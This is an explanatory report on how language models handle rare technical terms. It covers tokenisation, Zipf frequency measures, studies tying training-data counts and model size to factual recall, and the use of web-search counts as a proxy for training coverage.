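# How language models handle rare technical terms, and the role of training-data frequency

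## Rare terms, training text and how frequency is measured

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from its training text, which can contain trillions of words. Some words and facts appear there millions of times and others only a handful of times, and models tend to answer less reliably when a question depends on something that appears rarely. A rare term is a word, name or symbol that appears rarely in a model's training text, even if specialists such as kidney doctors use it every day.

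### Tokens and next-token training

A language model predicts tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, give the example "This is preposterous!" A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, might leave "this" and "is" whole and split "preposterous" into "prepo", "ster" and "ous". Vocabularies generally hold between 30,000 and 250,000 tokens, far too few for every word and name in the language to have its own.

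Frequency usually determines which words a model receives as single tokens. The most common tokenisation method is byte-pair encoding. *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (Berman and Stapleton, 2026) describes it step by step. The procedure starts from single characters, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a body of text, merges it into one new token wherever it occurs, and repeats. In English, "t" and "h" would merge early, and "th" and "e" soon after. After thousands of rounds, common words are single tokens, while rare words are still in pieces. A rare term therefore tends to be split into several tokens before the model's training begins.

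During training the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token which did come next gets a higher probability. Written out, training reduces the sum

−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

over the whole training text, where xₜ is the token at position t. Every occurrence counts once. A fact that occurs a million times pulls on the parameters a million times, and a fact that occurs twenty times pulls twenty times. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, add that later updates on commoner material can overwrite those few. A model can also often do better on this sum with a generic guess than with the rare fact, for instance that someone born in eighteenth-century France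 was a peasant. With vocabulary, a similar pull towards the familiar may produce silent substitution, in which a model treats an unfamiliar term as a more familiar one without saying so. All this is a reason to expect an effect of rarity, and it gives no size for the effect.

### Zipf's law and the Zipf value

Word frequencies are extremely unequal, but they follow a regular pattern. Zipf's law, named after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, holds that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank r, so f(r) ≈ f(1)/r. If the most common word in a collection occurs a million times, the thousandth should occur about a thousand times and the hundred-thousandth about ten times. Berman and Stapleton note that the law fits worst at the two ends. A few very common words occur more often than it predicts, and the rarest part of the list is irregular, with many words that occur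 exactly once.

Nobody has rigorously derived the law. Random typing on a keyboard with equally likely keys gives nearly the same curve, because any particular short string is more likely than any particular long one and there are far more long strings. That explanation is incomplete because English letters are not equally likely ("e" is about 170 times as common as "z"). The pattern also holds for names. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) charts mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training text of OLMo 2, a model with public training data. A few, such as the United States and France, account for a very large share of the mentions, and most occur far less often.

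Word frequencies range over so many orders of magnitude that they are easier to compare on a logarithmic scale. The usual one, the Zipf scale, comes from psychology. Van Heuven, Mandera and colleagues (2014) proposed it in *SUBTLEX-UK*, which counted some 201 million words of British television subtitles. About 80% of the distinct words occurred less than once per million, so the customary unit, occurrences per million, gave most of the vocabulary awkward fractional values. A word's Zipf value is the base-10 logarithm of its occurrences per billion words, so a word one point higher is ten times as frequent.

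| Zipf value | Occurrences per billion words | Examples from British subtitles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | antifungal, proofread |
| 2 | 100 | doorkeeper, sunshade |
| 3 | 1,000 | dumpling, insatiable |
| 4 | 10,000 | muffin, widespread |
| 5 | 100,000 | bedroom, spot |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | day, work |
| 7 | 10,000,000 | the, have |

A technical term that occurs 20 times in 10 billion words has a frequency of 2 per billion and a Zipf value of about 0.3 (log₁₀ 2), well below "antifungal". The subtitle collection is too small to measure such a term. The expected count in its 201 million words is 0.4, which most likely means no occurrences, and the formula that van Heuven and colleagues use for words with no occurrences gives them a Zipf value of 0.696. An ordinary frequency list can therefore make a very rare term look more common than it is.

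The Zipf value is also a rate, whereas a training count is the absolute number of times a term, or a pair of terms, occurs in a model's training text. The same 2 per billion comes to 2,000 occurrences in a trillion words. Which number matters more is not obvious. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tested small models trained on either 10 million or 100 million words. At the same low training count, the models trained on 100 million words handled words better, although the words' rate there was ten times lower. More training text overall seems to help a model make use of a few occurrences. When a developer keeps the training text secret, neither number is available, so researchers use a proxy, such as the number of results a search engine reports.

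### A rare word, a rare fact, rare notation

"Songster" is a rare word for a common idea. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) uses it in test sentences that draw on words with Zipf values between 1.2 and 2.2. A model that processes the word poorly has still been trained on many sentences about singers.

A fact can be rare even when the words that state it are common. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) discuss a question about which New York building was the tallest brick building in the world in 1930. The answer is the Chrysler Building, and the only unusual wording is the architect's name. But a page can name both the building and its architect without mentioning that the building is brick, so the fact may be much rarer than either name.

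Chemists write molecules for computers in a line notation called SMILES, in which aspirin is CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O. Aspirin is a familiar drug and each character in the string is ordinary, but the whole string is rare in general text. To interpret it, a model must either have been trained on text containing it or work through the rules of the notation.

Studies often mix these cases. Badhe and colleagues report that the literature has no agreed definition of "long-tail knowledge", a label that covers obscure people, specialist expertise, poorly documented languages and much else. The cases also overlap in practice, since obscure things tend to have obscure names. Counting methods can mix them too, because small choices change what "rare" means. White and Arase count the exact form in the sentence, so a seldom-used form of an everyday verb can qualify as rare. Algayres and colleagues add up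 the counts for a word's common inflected forms and drop the word from their candidate list if the total is too high, because the concept behind it may be quite frequent. The country counts for OLMo 2 combine "U.S.A.", "United States" and "the U.S.". This suits a study of what a model has learned about countries, but it would hide any difficulty with one of the names.

### Correlation and cause

Suppose that accuracy falls as training counts fall. Rarity may be the cause, but rare terms differ from common ones in other ways too.

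Rare terms tend to belong to harder subjects and to make test items harder. White and Arase had three native English speakers judge 720 of their sentence pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. On the constructions where models did worse with rarer words, speakers who made a choice picked the grammatical sentence 97.7% of the time with common words and 87.7% with very rare ones, and "cannot decide" responses rose from 15.6% to 32.5%. When White and Arase kept only the pairs on which at least two speakers chose the intended sentence, the models' decline on those constructions shrank from 6.7 points to 4.2, which suggests that some of the original decline was due to the sentences rather than the models.

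Kandpal and colleagues found the reverse for factual questions. They counted the training documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer, and human accuracy was highest where this relevant document count was lowest. However, their annotators had the necessary background text in front of them, and Wikipedia pages on obscure subjects are shorter. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the low-count questions were not badly posed, but weaker evidence that their subjects were not more difficult.

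Rare terms also have fewer good sources. Twenty occurrences of a term might be twenty explanations or twenty lines in a parts catalogue, and the count would be the same. Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 documents that their method had marked as relevant and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained some useful information, and the rest contained none. How a page refers to something may matter too. *LMEnt* (2025) found that the frequency of a fact did not fully explain which facts a model learned and forgot, and then distinguished pages that name Donald Trump from pages that refer only to "the 47th president".

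Splitting words into tokens could also cause errors, even for frequent words, because a model has to assemble a split word from pieces that also occur in unrelated words. White and Arase compared sentences of matched token length and still found the overall decline, so splitting does not fully explain it, at least for grammar.

*MORFES* (2026), a test of word endings in Modern Greek, favours less common words because a model may produce the right form of a common word from memory, without applying the rule. If a model does worse on rare words, the cause may therefore be a weak grasp of the rule rather than any particular difficulty with rare words.

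Changing the training text is the cleanest way to separate cause from correlation. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, then trained it again after deleting all the documents relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the collection. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents and hardly at all on those that had few. This is fairly strong evidence that text about a fact causes a model to learn it. It does not show whether an unfamiliar word lowers accuracy when the training text covers the underlying fact well.

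The frequency of a name does not always predict how much it helps a model. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the real names in 100 documents with invented ones and measured how much accuracy OLMo-3-7B-Think lost when reasoning from those documents. If familiar names had been helping the model, accuracy should have fallen most on documents with the most frequent names. The study found no clear relationship (correlation −0.103, 95% interval −0.252 to 0.028). Frequency probably matters more for closed-book questions, which a model must answer from what it learned in training.

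### Grouped averages and single questions

Plots of accuracy against frequency usually show a smooth climb, and part of the smoothness comes from averaging. Kandpal and colleagues, for instance, average over all questions with 1 to 10 relevant documents, then all with 10 to 100, and so on. *Relationships Between Group Averages and Individual Observations* (Abel and Waugh, 1966) illustrates the effect with data on 80 low-income families. Across individual families, the squared correlation between income and food consumption was 0.24. When Abel and Waugh sorted the same families into seven income groups and correlated the averages, it was 0.75. The slope of the fitted line was the same in both cases. Averaging raised the correlation because it canceled differences between families with similar incomes.

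Grouping by some third property can distort a correlation more, and even reverse its sign. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* found that the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy in 1930 US census figures was 0.118 across individuals but −0.619 across nine regions. Language-model studies mostly group by frequency itself, so, as in Abel and Waugh's case, the correlation looks stronger than it is but the slope is about right.

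In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) plot the average accuracy of Pythia-12B, an open model, in 20 frequency bins. Across single items in the same data, the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of how often the training text mentions the subject is 0.218, so log frequency accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy.

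A figure that low is compatible with a large effect. Suppose the chance of a right answer rises evenly from 30% for the rarest subjects to 70% for the most common, with questions spread evenly across that range. Averages over large bins would correlate almost perfectly with log frequency, while single right-or-wrong answers would correlate at only about 0.23. The binned figures are suitable for describing the general trend, but the weak item-level correlation is the relevant one for deciding whether a particular answer is safe.

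Rank correlations leave out even more, because they measure only order. Algayres and colleagues report a rank correlation of 1 between frequency bin and score, but it would be 1 whether accuracy fell by one point or by fifty. Accuracy fell by 21 points for the models that learned from 10 million words and by 16 for those that learned from 100 million. White and Arase found rank correlations of 0.979 to 0.993 between word frequency and the probability that models gave to grammatical sentences. But rare words also made the ungrammatical sentences less probable, and the models' accuracy in preferring the grammatical sentence to the ungrammatical one fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points from common to very rare words.

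### The word or the knowledge

The central question is how much of the error on rare terms comes from the word itself and how much from missing knowledge. Asking for the same fact under different names can help separate the two. Nishida and colleagues did this in a pilot with Pythia-12B and 14,489 pairs of questions. One question in each pair used the title of a Wikipedia article, such as Pelé, and the other used a name that redirects to it, such as Edson Arantes do Nascimento. The model answered only one of the two questions correctly in 23.7% of pairs.

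By their counts, the model failed 9,596 times under the alternative name. In 2,821 of those cases (29%), it had answered correctly under the usual name, which suggests that the name was the obstacle. In the other 6,775, it failed under both names. It may not have known the fact, but a third name or another wording might have worked. In another 608 pairs, the model answered correctly only under the alternative name. In a similar example from their main dataset, it gave baseball as the sport of José García Castro but correctly gave soccer for the same man as "Pepillo II". So the article title doesn't always get the best result, and some of the differences between names may be due to chance. Alternative names are not always rarer, and Pythia-12B is an old and fairly small model, so 29% is a first estimate for one case and may not apply to larger models or technical vocabulary.

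## How recall depends on training counts and model size

When a model lacks a fact, a likely reason is that the fact seldom appeared in its training text. Two early studies linked errors to training counts. Both mainly used models whose developers had published the training text.

### Frequent and infrequent numbers

A model that has learned to multiply should do about as well on 23 × 18 as on 24 × 18, however often 23 and 24 appear in its training text. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, using three models from the research group EleutherAI, which had released both the models and their training text, an 800-gigabyte collection called the Pile. They counted how often numbers appeared in the Pile, then gave the models thousands of problems with a first number below 100 and a second number from 1 to 50. Most prompts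 began with a few solved examples.

Their main measure is the performance gap. For each first number, they averaged the model's accuracy over all the problems that begin with it. They then ranked the numbers by training count and calculated

Δ = accuracy on the most frequent tenth − accuracy on the least frequent tenth.

The table gives some results for GPT-J-6B, the largest of the three models, with 6 billion parameters. For the time conversions, the ranking uses how often the number and the unit occur within five words of each other.

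| Task | Solved examples in prompt | Overall accuracy | Performance gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0 | 1.6% | 8.4 |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2% | 16.8 |
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9% | 77.6 |
| Years to months | 16 | 56.7% | 58.7 |
| Decades to years | 16 | 100% | 0 |

Even the least frequent of these numbers occur in the Pile on the order of millions of times, so the study compares frequencies far above those of most technical terms. Common numbers also tend to be small or round, and multiplying by 10 is easier than by 87. Razeghi and colleagues made no causal claim and warned that they might not have eliminated every confounding factor.

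The gap also depends on how hard the task is for the model. With no solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J-6B failed nearly every addition, which left little room for a gap. Converting decades to years only requires appending a zero, and the model succeeded at this with common and rare numbers alike. The gap was widest on tasks of moderate difficulty. For the same reason, a better model can show a larger gap than a worse one. The two smaller models were less accurate overall, and frequency affected them much less than it affected GPT-J-6B.

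### Counting the documents behind a fact

Kandpal and colleagues studied facts instead of arithmetic, so they needed a way to count how often a fact appears in text. Searching for one exact sentence would miss other wordings of the same fact. They used entity linking, in which software identifies the encyclopedia entry that each name in a text refers to, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" count as the same person. They ran a linker over 2.1 terabytes of text from five collections and stored a list of the documents that mention each entity. The linking took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

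They then linked the questions from two standard quiz collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. One question asks in what city the poet Dante was born, and the accepted answers are "Florence", "City of Florence" and "Italy". They took the entity that occurs most often among the accepted answers, here Florence, and then the entity in the question that shares the most documents with it, here Dante. The relevant document count is the number of documents linked to both entities. Kandpal and colleagues dropped questions with a count of zero, because a linking error was the most likely reason. Their results therefore do not cover facts that are absent from the training text.

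Accuracy rose steadily with the number of relevant training documents. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly at around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% at around 10,000, a gain of roughly 10 points for every tenfold increase. Model size mattered even for well-documented facts. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model, which has 560 million parameters.

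The number of documents that mention only the question's subject, or only the answer, predicts accuracy less well. Both counts correlate with accuracy across the whole set of questions, but neither is related to accuracy among questions whose subject and answer appear together in fewer than five documents. Apparently, a model is not much more likely to recall a rare fact when its subject is famous.

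The causal evidence comes from the retraining experiment, in which Kandpal and colleagues deleted the documents relevant to 100 TriviaQA questions from each tenfold band of document counts. The retrained model was slightly worse overall because it had 30% fewer training steps, so they compared it with the original only on the questions whose documents they had deleted. This comparison still includes the general decline, but a slight decline could hardly explain the large drop they saw on well-documented questions. Because the experiment removed all of the relevant documents, it shows that they matter but not how much accuracy a model would lose if 1,000 documents became 100.

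Kandpal and colleagues expected little benefit from training on more text, since the curve implies only a small gain from, say, five times as much. They also expected little from more varied sources, because a fact that is rare in one large collection is usually rare in the others. When they counted the relevant documents for the same questions in each of the five collections, the rank correlations between collections ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. Giving the models retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs worked better and largely removed the low accuracy on rare facts.

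"Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge" plots BLOOM's accuracy on Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents against the logarithm of model size. A straight line fits the results closely (R² = 0.98). If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, several million times as many as BLOOM-176B, to match the accuracy of people or of a strong system built for the task. The paper's introduction gives a different figure, 10¹⁵.

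Forecasts of the model size needed to reach a target score are very sensitive to the slope, the number of points gained with each tenfold increase in size. Suppose a model with 10¹¹ parameters scores 15% and the target is 50%. At 5 points per tenfold increase, reaching the target takes seven increases, or 10¹⁸ parameters. At 8.75 points, it takes four, or 10¹⁵ parameters, which is a thousand times fewer.

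### Medical terms and drug facts

Buhnila, Sinha and Constant (2025) tested medical vocabulary in *TrackList*, whereas quiz questions mostly concern people, places and works of art. Their dataset has 6,170 annotated terms with reference answers, machine-translated from French. They asked small open models to define each term, give examples, give another name, paraphrase it or explain it, and counted the training documents that contain the term. "Cancer" appears in about 51 million documents and "lymphocytic bacterial meningitis" in two. They used BERTScore, an automatic measure, to rate how closely each answer resembled the reference in meaning.

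BERTScore correlated only weakly with the logarithm of the document count. For OLMo-1B, a model with a billion parameters, the correlation was 0.27 for definitions, 0.15 for alternative names and 0.05 for examples. Even for definitions, frequency accounts for only about 7% of the variation, close to the 5% in Nishida and colleagues' item-level data. For definitions from Pythia-1B, the correlation was slightly negative.

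This is poor evidence either way. BERTScore measures resemblance rather than accuracy, so a model that simply repeats a term when asked for another name for it gets a high score. Some of the counts include unrelated uses, since words such as "control" and "function" often come from computer code. Many of the rarest entries are long phrases made of fairly common words, such as "work-related musculoskeletal disorders of the upper limbs and neck", where only the exact combination is rare. The paper also contradicts itself, reporting worse answers on rare terms in its introduction and more accurate ones in its conclusion.

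In November 2026, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma made a much better comparison in *LABEL*, between two kinds of fact about the same drug: the conditions it treats (indications) and the conditions in which a patient must not take it (contraindications). Ciprofloxacin, for instance, is a common antibiotic, but it can worsen muscle weakness in people with myasthenia gravis. Both kinds of question use the same drug name, so neither the name's rarity nor the drug's fame can explain a difference between them.

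The researchers drew three facts of each kind for 574 drugs from a medical database and searched for the disease names in each drug's Wikipedia article and in 40 research abstracts. They also checked the official US labels of the 472 drugs that had one. To measure accuracy, they gave Qwen2.5, a family of open models, five-option questions on 600 facts of each kind, where guessing would score 20%.

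| | Indications | Contraindications |
|---|---|---|
| Named in Wikipedia article | 20.3% | 9.8% |
| Named in research abstracts | 26.3% | 11.4% |
| Named in official label | 23.7% | 22.9% |
| Accuracy, 0.5 billion parameters | 31.5% | 22.2% |
| Accuracy, 14 billion parameters | 49.8% | 27.2% |

The larger model was 18 points better on indications, which prose covers well, but only 5 points better on contraindications, which prose covers less well. The gap between the two kinds of fact therefore grew from about 9 points to 23. The more capable model also had the larger gap in arithmetic.

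Rayeed and colleagues can show only a correlation, because Qwen's developers keep the training text secret and Wikipedia and the abstracts are proxies for it. Coverage cannot be the whole explanation, because even when the Wikipedia article named the fact, the largest model got 84.2% of indications right but only 40.0% of contraindications. Rayeed and colleagues suggest that articles state a drug's uses at the start and leave its warnings in long lists. A drug's uses may also be easier to guess from its general type. Difficulty with reading about risk is an unlikely cause, because in a separate test of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, adding a passage that named the disease raised average accuracy by 14.2 points for contraindications and 11.1 for indications.

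### Why repetition helps

Each occurrence of a fact adjusts the model's parameters only slightly, and the effect can fade. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an experiment in which Chang and colleagues (2024) inserted invented facts into a model's training text and tracked the probability the model gave them. The probability rose in many small steps, and these gains gradually decayed unless the fact appeared again. A fact that recurs often therefore keeps most of its gains, while a rare one may lose them before it next appears.

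Recall also depends on how varied the wording is in the training data. *Facts in Stats* reports work in which models could answer questions about a fact only if they had seen it in several sentence patterns during training. Twenty copies of one catalogue entry should therefore help a model recall a term less than twenty independent explanations would.

Repetition is also necessary because a model can store only a limited amount of information. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this capacity in bits. Recording one of D equally likely values takes log₂ D bits, so a yes-or-no choice takes one bit. They trained models of many sizes only on generated biographies of invented people, so they knew exactly how much information the training text contained. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit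 per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times.

The biographies allow a worked example. The generator picks each person's details at random from fixed lists:

| Detail | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Main subject | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| City of work | fixed by employer | 0 |

One biography contains about 46.6 bits, not counting the few bits for the person's name and pronoun. At 2 bits per parameter, a billion-parameter model can store 2 billion bits, or about 43 million biographies. With only 100 exposures per fact, the same model stores about 21 million.

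Other methods give somewhat different figures. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-type models. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) found that the number of facts a model can store rises in proportion to its size, including facts from Wikidata, a public database. But the same paper reports that low-frequency facts are hard to memorise during general training.

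By these estimates, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li believe exceeds everything in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. Real models of that size still fail on many facts in Wikipedia, partly because ordinary training text is full of other material. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed each token of useful biographies with seven tokens of junk, the capacity for useful facts fell, and it fell further when those facts appeared less often. The drop was a factor of 20 at 100 exposures to each useful fact, 3 at 300 exposures, and 1.3 at 1,000.

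Storage also depended on whether useful text was marked. When every useful passage began with a special marker, much as a web address might identify a reliable site, the loss of storage efficiency at 100 exposures shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. These experiments used artificial text, and the lowest exposure in their main results was 100, so they don't directly estimate how efficiently a model would store a specialist fact that occurs twenty times. The trend suggests that it would do so even less efficiently.

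### What larger models recall

If capacity rises with size, larger models should recall rarer facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested this on 201 models with questions they could not answer by reasoning, such as what year a particular museum opened or what field a little-known computer scientist works in. Among the 93 open models of known size, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 15.9 points to the overall score. On this trend, a model with 10 billion parameters would score about 40% and one with a trillion about 72%.

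Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of difficulty by testing six models, from the smallest to one of the strongest. Each question's tier depends on the smallest model that answered it correctly. The highest tier holds the questions that all six models failed.

| Tier | Smallest ladder model to answer | Points gained per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 billion parameters | 7.2 |
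| 2 | 7.6 billion | 14.4 |
| 3 | 32 billion | 27.5 |
| 4 | 235 billion | 29.7 |
| 5 | 1 trillion | 22.4 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size undisclosed) | 7.7 |
| 7 | none | about 2 |

Nearly all models answer the easiest questions and nearly all of the open ones fail the hardest, so size makes the most difference in the middle. Li describes accuracy in each tier with an S-shaped curve,

accuracy = L / (1 + exp(−k(log N − m))),

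where N is the number of parameters, L is the highest accuracy the curve reaches, k sets its steepness and m is the value of log N at which accuracy is half of L. Harder tiers have a larger m. As models grow, they pass from the flat lower part of a tier's curve to the steep part and then to the flat top. The gap between common and rare facts would therefore widen at first and narrow later, which fits both the arithmetic results and the growing difference in LABEL. Some of the pattern in the table comes from the way the ladder defines the tiers, however. The tiers also rank questions by how hard models find them, so they are not direct evidence about training counts.

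Li therefore compared the results with outside measures of prominence. On 345 questions about computer scientists, models were right on average 7% of the time for people with fewer than 100 citations and 59% for people with at least 10,000. Citations and a related index together explained only about 35% of the variation between researchers. Models averaged 34% on researchers with neither a very popular software tool nor a Wikipedia page of their own, and at least 86% on those with either, whatever their citation count. Tutorials and blog posts about a tool repeat its author's name, and training text probably contains far more of these than of research papers. After Li controlled for citations, models scored lower on researchers with common East Asian surnames (22.6%) than on people with distinctive names (44.6%). The training count for a shared name combines mentions of many people, so it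 is a poor measure of how often any one of them appears.

In the same test, Li asked models to name institutions and places and to give the year each was founded or opened. For obscure ones, with Wikipedia pages in at most five languages, models got the name right 29.9% of the time and the year 25.9%. For prominent ones, with pages in at least 16 languages, the figures were 72.8% and 47.3%, a gain of 43 points for names and 21 for years. A famous bridge appears in thousands of documents, but few of them give its opening year. The smaller gain for years agrees with Kandpal and colleagues' finding that recall of a fact depends on training documents that contain that fact.

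Better training methods do not seem to have substituted for size in factual recall. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found no significant improvement in recall over time once size was held constant. Small models improved quickly on reasoning tests over the same period. Reasoning methods can become more compact, but an arbitrary fact such as a founding year takes about the same number of bits to store in any model.

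### Stored facts that models fail to recall

A model that answers a question wrongly may still have stored the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave the model the article's text up to the point where the answer appears and asked it to continue the text or answer a question about the next fact. To test recall, they asked four questions without that text. Two asked for the second item in the fact, such as where Oasis played their first concert. The other two asked for the first item, such as which band played its first concert at the Boardwalk club.

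By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts. They still failed to recall between a quarter and a third when they answered directly. For Gemini 3 Pro, the researchers compared facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth:

| Gemini 3 Pro | Least visited pages | Most visited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
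| Stored facts recalled directly | 63.3% | 84.6% |

Storage differed by 5 points and recall by 21, so rarity mostly affected whether this model could recall a fact it had stored. Smaller models showed much larger differences in storage. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored and could not otherwise work out fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Failures to recall stored facts became more common as model size increased.

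The scoring rules exaggerate the contrast somewhat. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but as recalled only if the model answers all four questions correctly. If the four questions were independent, a model that answered each one correctly 96% of the time would recall 85% of facts, and a model that did so 89% of the time would recall only 63%. A 7-point difference on single questions would become a 22-point difference in recall. The passage before the answer may also make some answers easier to guess. The main finding probably still holds, but a user who asks one question in the usual direction should expect a smaller drop in recall for rare facts than the table suggests.

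Many current models can generate intermediate text, which developers call thinking, before they answer. Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20.1 points on facts from little-visited pages and 11.3 on facts from popular ones, which narrowed the gap between them from about 21 points to 12.5. Calderon and colleagues argue that thinking helps a model find stored facts, because their questions need no chain of reasoning and thinking helped much less with facts the model had not stored.

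Li found a smaller benefit. Across 30 pairs of models with and without thinking, accuracy rose by 2.3 points on average, and the benefit disappeared in the hardest tier. Some models refused more questions when thinking, which lowered their scores. Li's hardest questions are also more obscure than most of Wikipedia, so the models had probably stored fewer of the answers.

Further training can improve recall too. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) improved direct recall without adding new facts by using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The method only works if the model already produces the right answer some of the time, so it cannot help with a fact the model never learned.

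### The forecast and current models

The forecast of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ parameters now looks far too high. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, answered 16.5% of Li's sixth-tier questions without thinking and 46.4% with thinking. GPT-5.5 answered 67.4% without thinking. Its size is undisclosed, but Li estimates that it stores about as much as an open model with 4.7 trillion parameters would, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 15 trillion. Even the top of that range is less than a sixtieth of the low end of the forecast. Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly 95% of the facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages in Calderon and colleagues' sample.

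The comparison is indirect because the newer tests use different questions, are harder in some respects and easier in others, and measure prominence by page views or citations instead of relevant document counts. Still, the original forecast assumed that later models would follow BLOOM's slope, which was probably too shallow. Later models have trained on much more text, so they have seen each rare fact more often. Li's finding that training methods have not improved factual recall at a given size does not rule this out, because it covers only models from late 2023 onward, after BLOOM.

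Scores on difficult closed-book questions have continued to rise in 2026. The independent tester Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of such questions in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The best accuracy it listed rose from 57% in the spring, by GPT-5.5, to 67% by September, by Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Fable 5.1 also leads with 68% on the revised version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), but this version leaves out questions that most models had come to answer correctly, so its 68% is hard to compare with the earlier 67%. The best model still misses about a third of the questions, though Artificial Analysis selects them for difficulty and does not report how rare each fact is.

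Common facts have become a poor test of the strongest models. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) notes that these models increasingly give the same accepted answers to common questions, so it uses rare facts instead. Rarity still greatly reduces recall. In Li's seventh tier, where the researchers' median citation count is 325, compared with 6,859 in the third, the best models score only about 22 to 28%, and some of their correct answers are probably lucky guesses. Larger models can reliably recall much rarer facts than smaller models can, but many specialist facts are still too rare for them to recall reliably.

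## Web-search counts as a proxy for training coverage

Most leading developers keep their training text secret, including OpenAI for GPT-4 and Google for Gemini. For such models, researchers can use the search-result count, the number of results a search engine reports for a query, as a proxy for the training count.

### From search results to training text

The proxy depends on four assumptions. Google's reported count must reflect how many pages in its index contain the phrase. The index must resemble the pages developers collect, often from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. Developers' filters must keep pages about rare and common subjects at similar rates. Finally, the number of pages must reflect the number of occurrences, although a page counts once however often it repeats the phrase.

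The proxy does not have to give the right number. If a term's training count is always the same fraction c of its search-result count S, then

log(training count) = log c + log S,

so every term shifts by the same amount on a logarithmic scale, and the terms keep their order and spacing. The proxy fails when c differs between terms. For example, a filter that discards pages made up mostly of lists would remove more of the pages that print disease codes than of the pages that discuss the diseases. Books and subscription journals also change the fraction, because a developer may train on text that a search engine does not show. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, note that developers filter Common Crawl so heavily that outsiders cannot tell what remains.

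### Search counts before large language models

Linguists and computer scientists used search counts long before anyone applied them to language models. In the mid-2000s, Cilibrasi and Vitányi, in *The Google Similarity Distance*, used them to measure how closely two words are related. Their formula is

NGD(x, y) = [max(log f(x), log f(y)) − log f(x, y)] / [log N − min(log f(x), log f(y))],

where f(x) is the number of pages containing x, f(x, y) is the number containing both words, and N is the number of pages in the index. A value of 0 means that the words always occur together, and a value near 1 means that they are unrelated. Google reported 46.7 million pages for "horse", 12.2 million for "rider" and 2.63 million for both, out of about 8.06 billion, which gives a distance of 0.443.

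Cilibrasi and Vitányi had calculated a distance of 0.460 in the same way when the index was about half the size. "Horse" appeared on 0.55% of pages in the smaller index and 0.58% in the larger one. This supports the idea that a word's share of the web stays fairly constant across large collections, at least for common words. They also warned that Google's counts were inaccurate, partly because Google estimated them from samples.

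*Using the Web as an Implicit Training Set* (Nakov, 2007) examined the inaccuracies of web-search counts in detail. In June 2005, MSN Search reported 60,219,609 pages for "cell", while Google and Yahoo gave rounded estimates of 397,000,000 and 637,000,000. Google probably stopped scanning its index once it had enough results to show, then extrapolated. For the misspelt phrase "searches engines", it reported 10,200 pages but could list only 340. Search engines also ignored punctuation, so the phrase "health care" matched a sentence containing "if you care about health, care about fitness".

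Nakov then tested how much these faults matter. The methods he tested compared search counts for parts of a three-word phrase to decide how its words group, as in "[tumor suppressor] protein" but "world [food production]". With counts from MSN Search, one method's accuracy was 70.1% on 1 May 2005 and 79.9% on 7 June, and another's rose from 74.7% to 95.1% in nine days. Google's counts gave steadier results, and most of the differences between dates and engines were not statistically significant, so Nakov concluded that such experiments are reasonably reproducible. However, results varied most for methods that relied on small counts, which are what rare terms have.

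### Codes for medical and biological concepts

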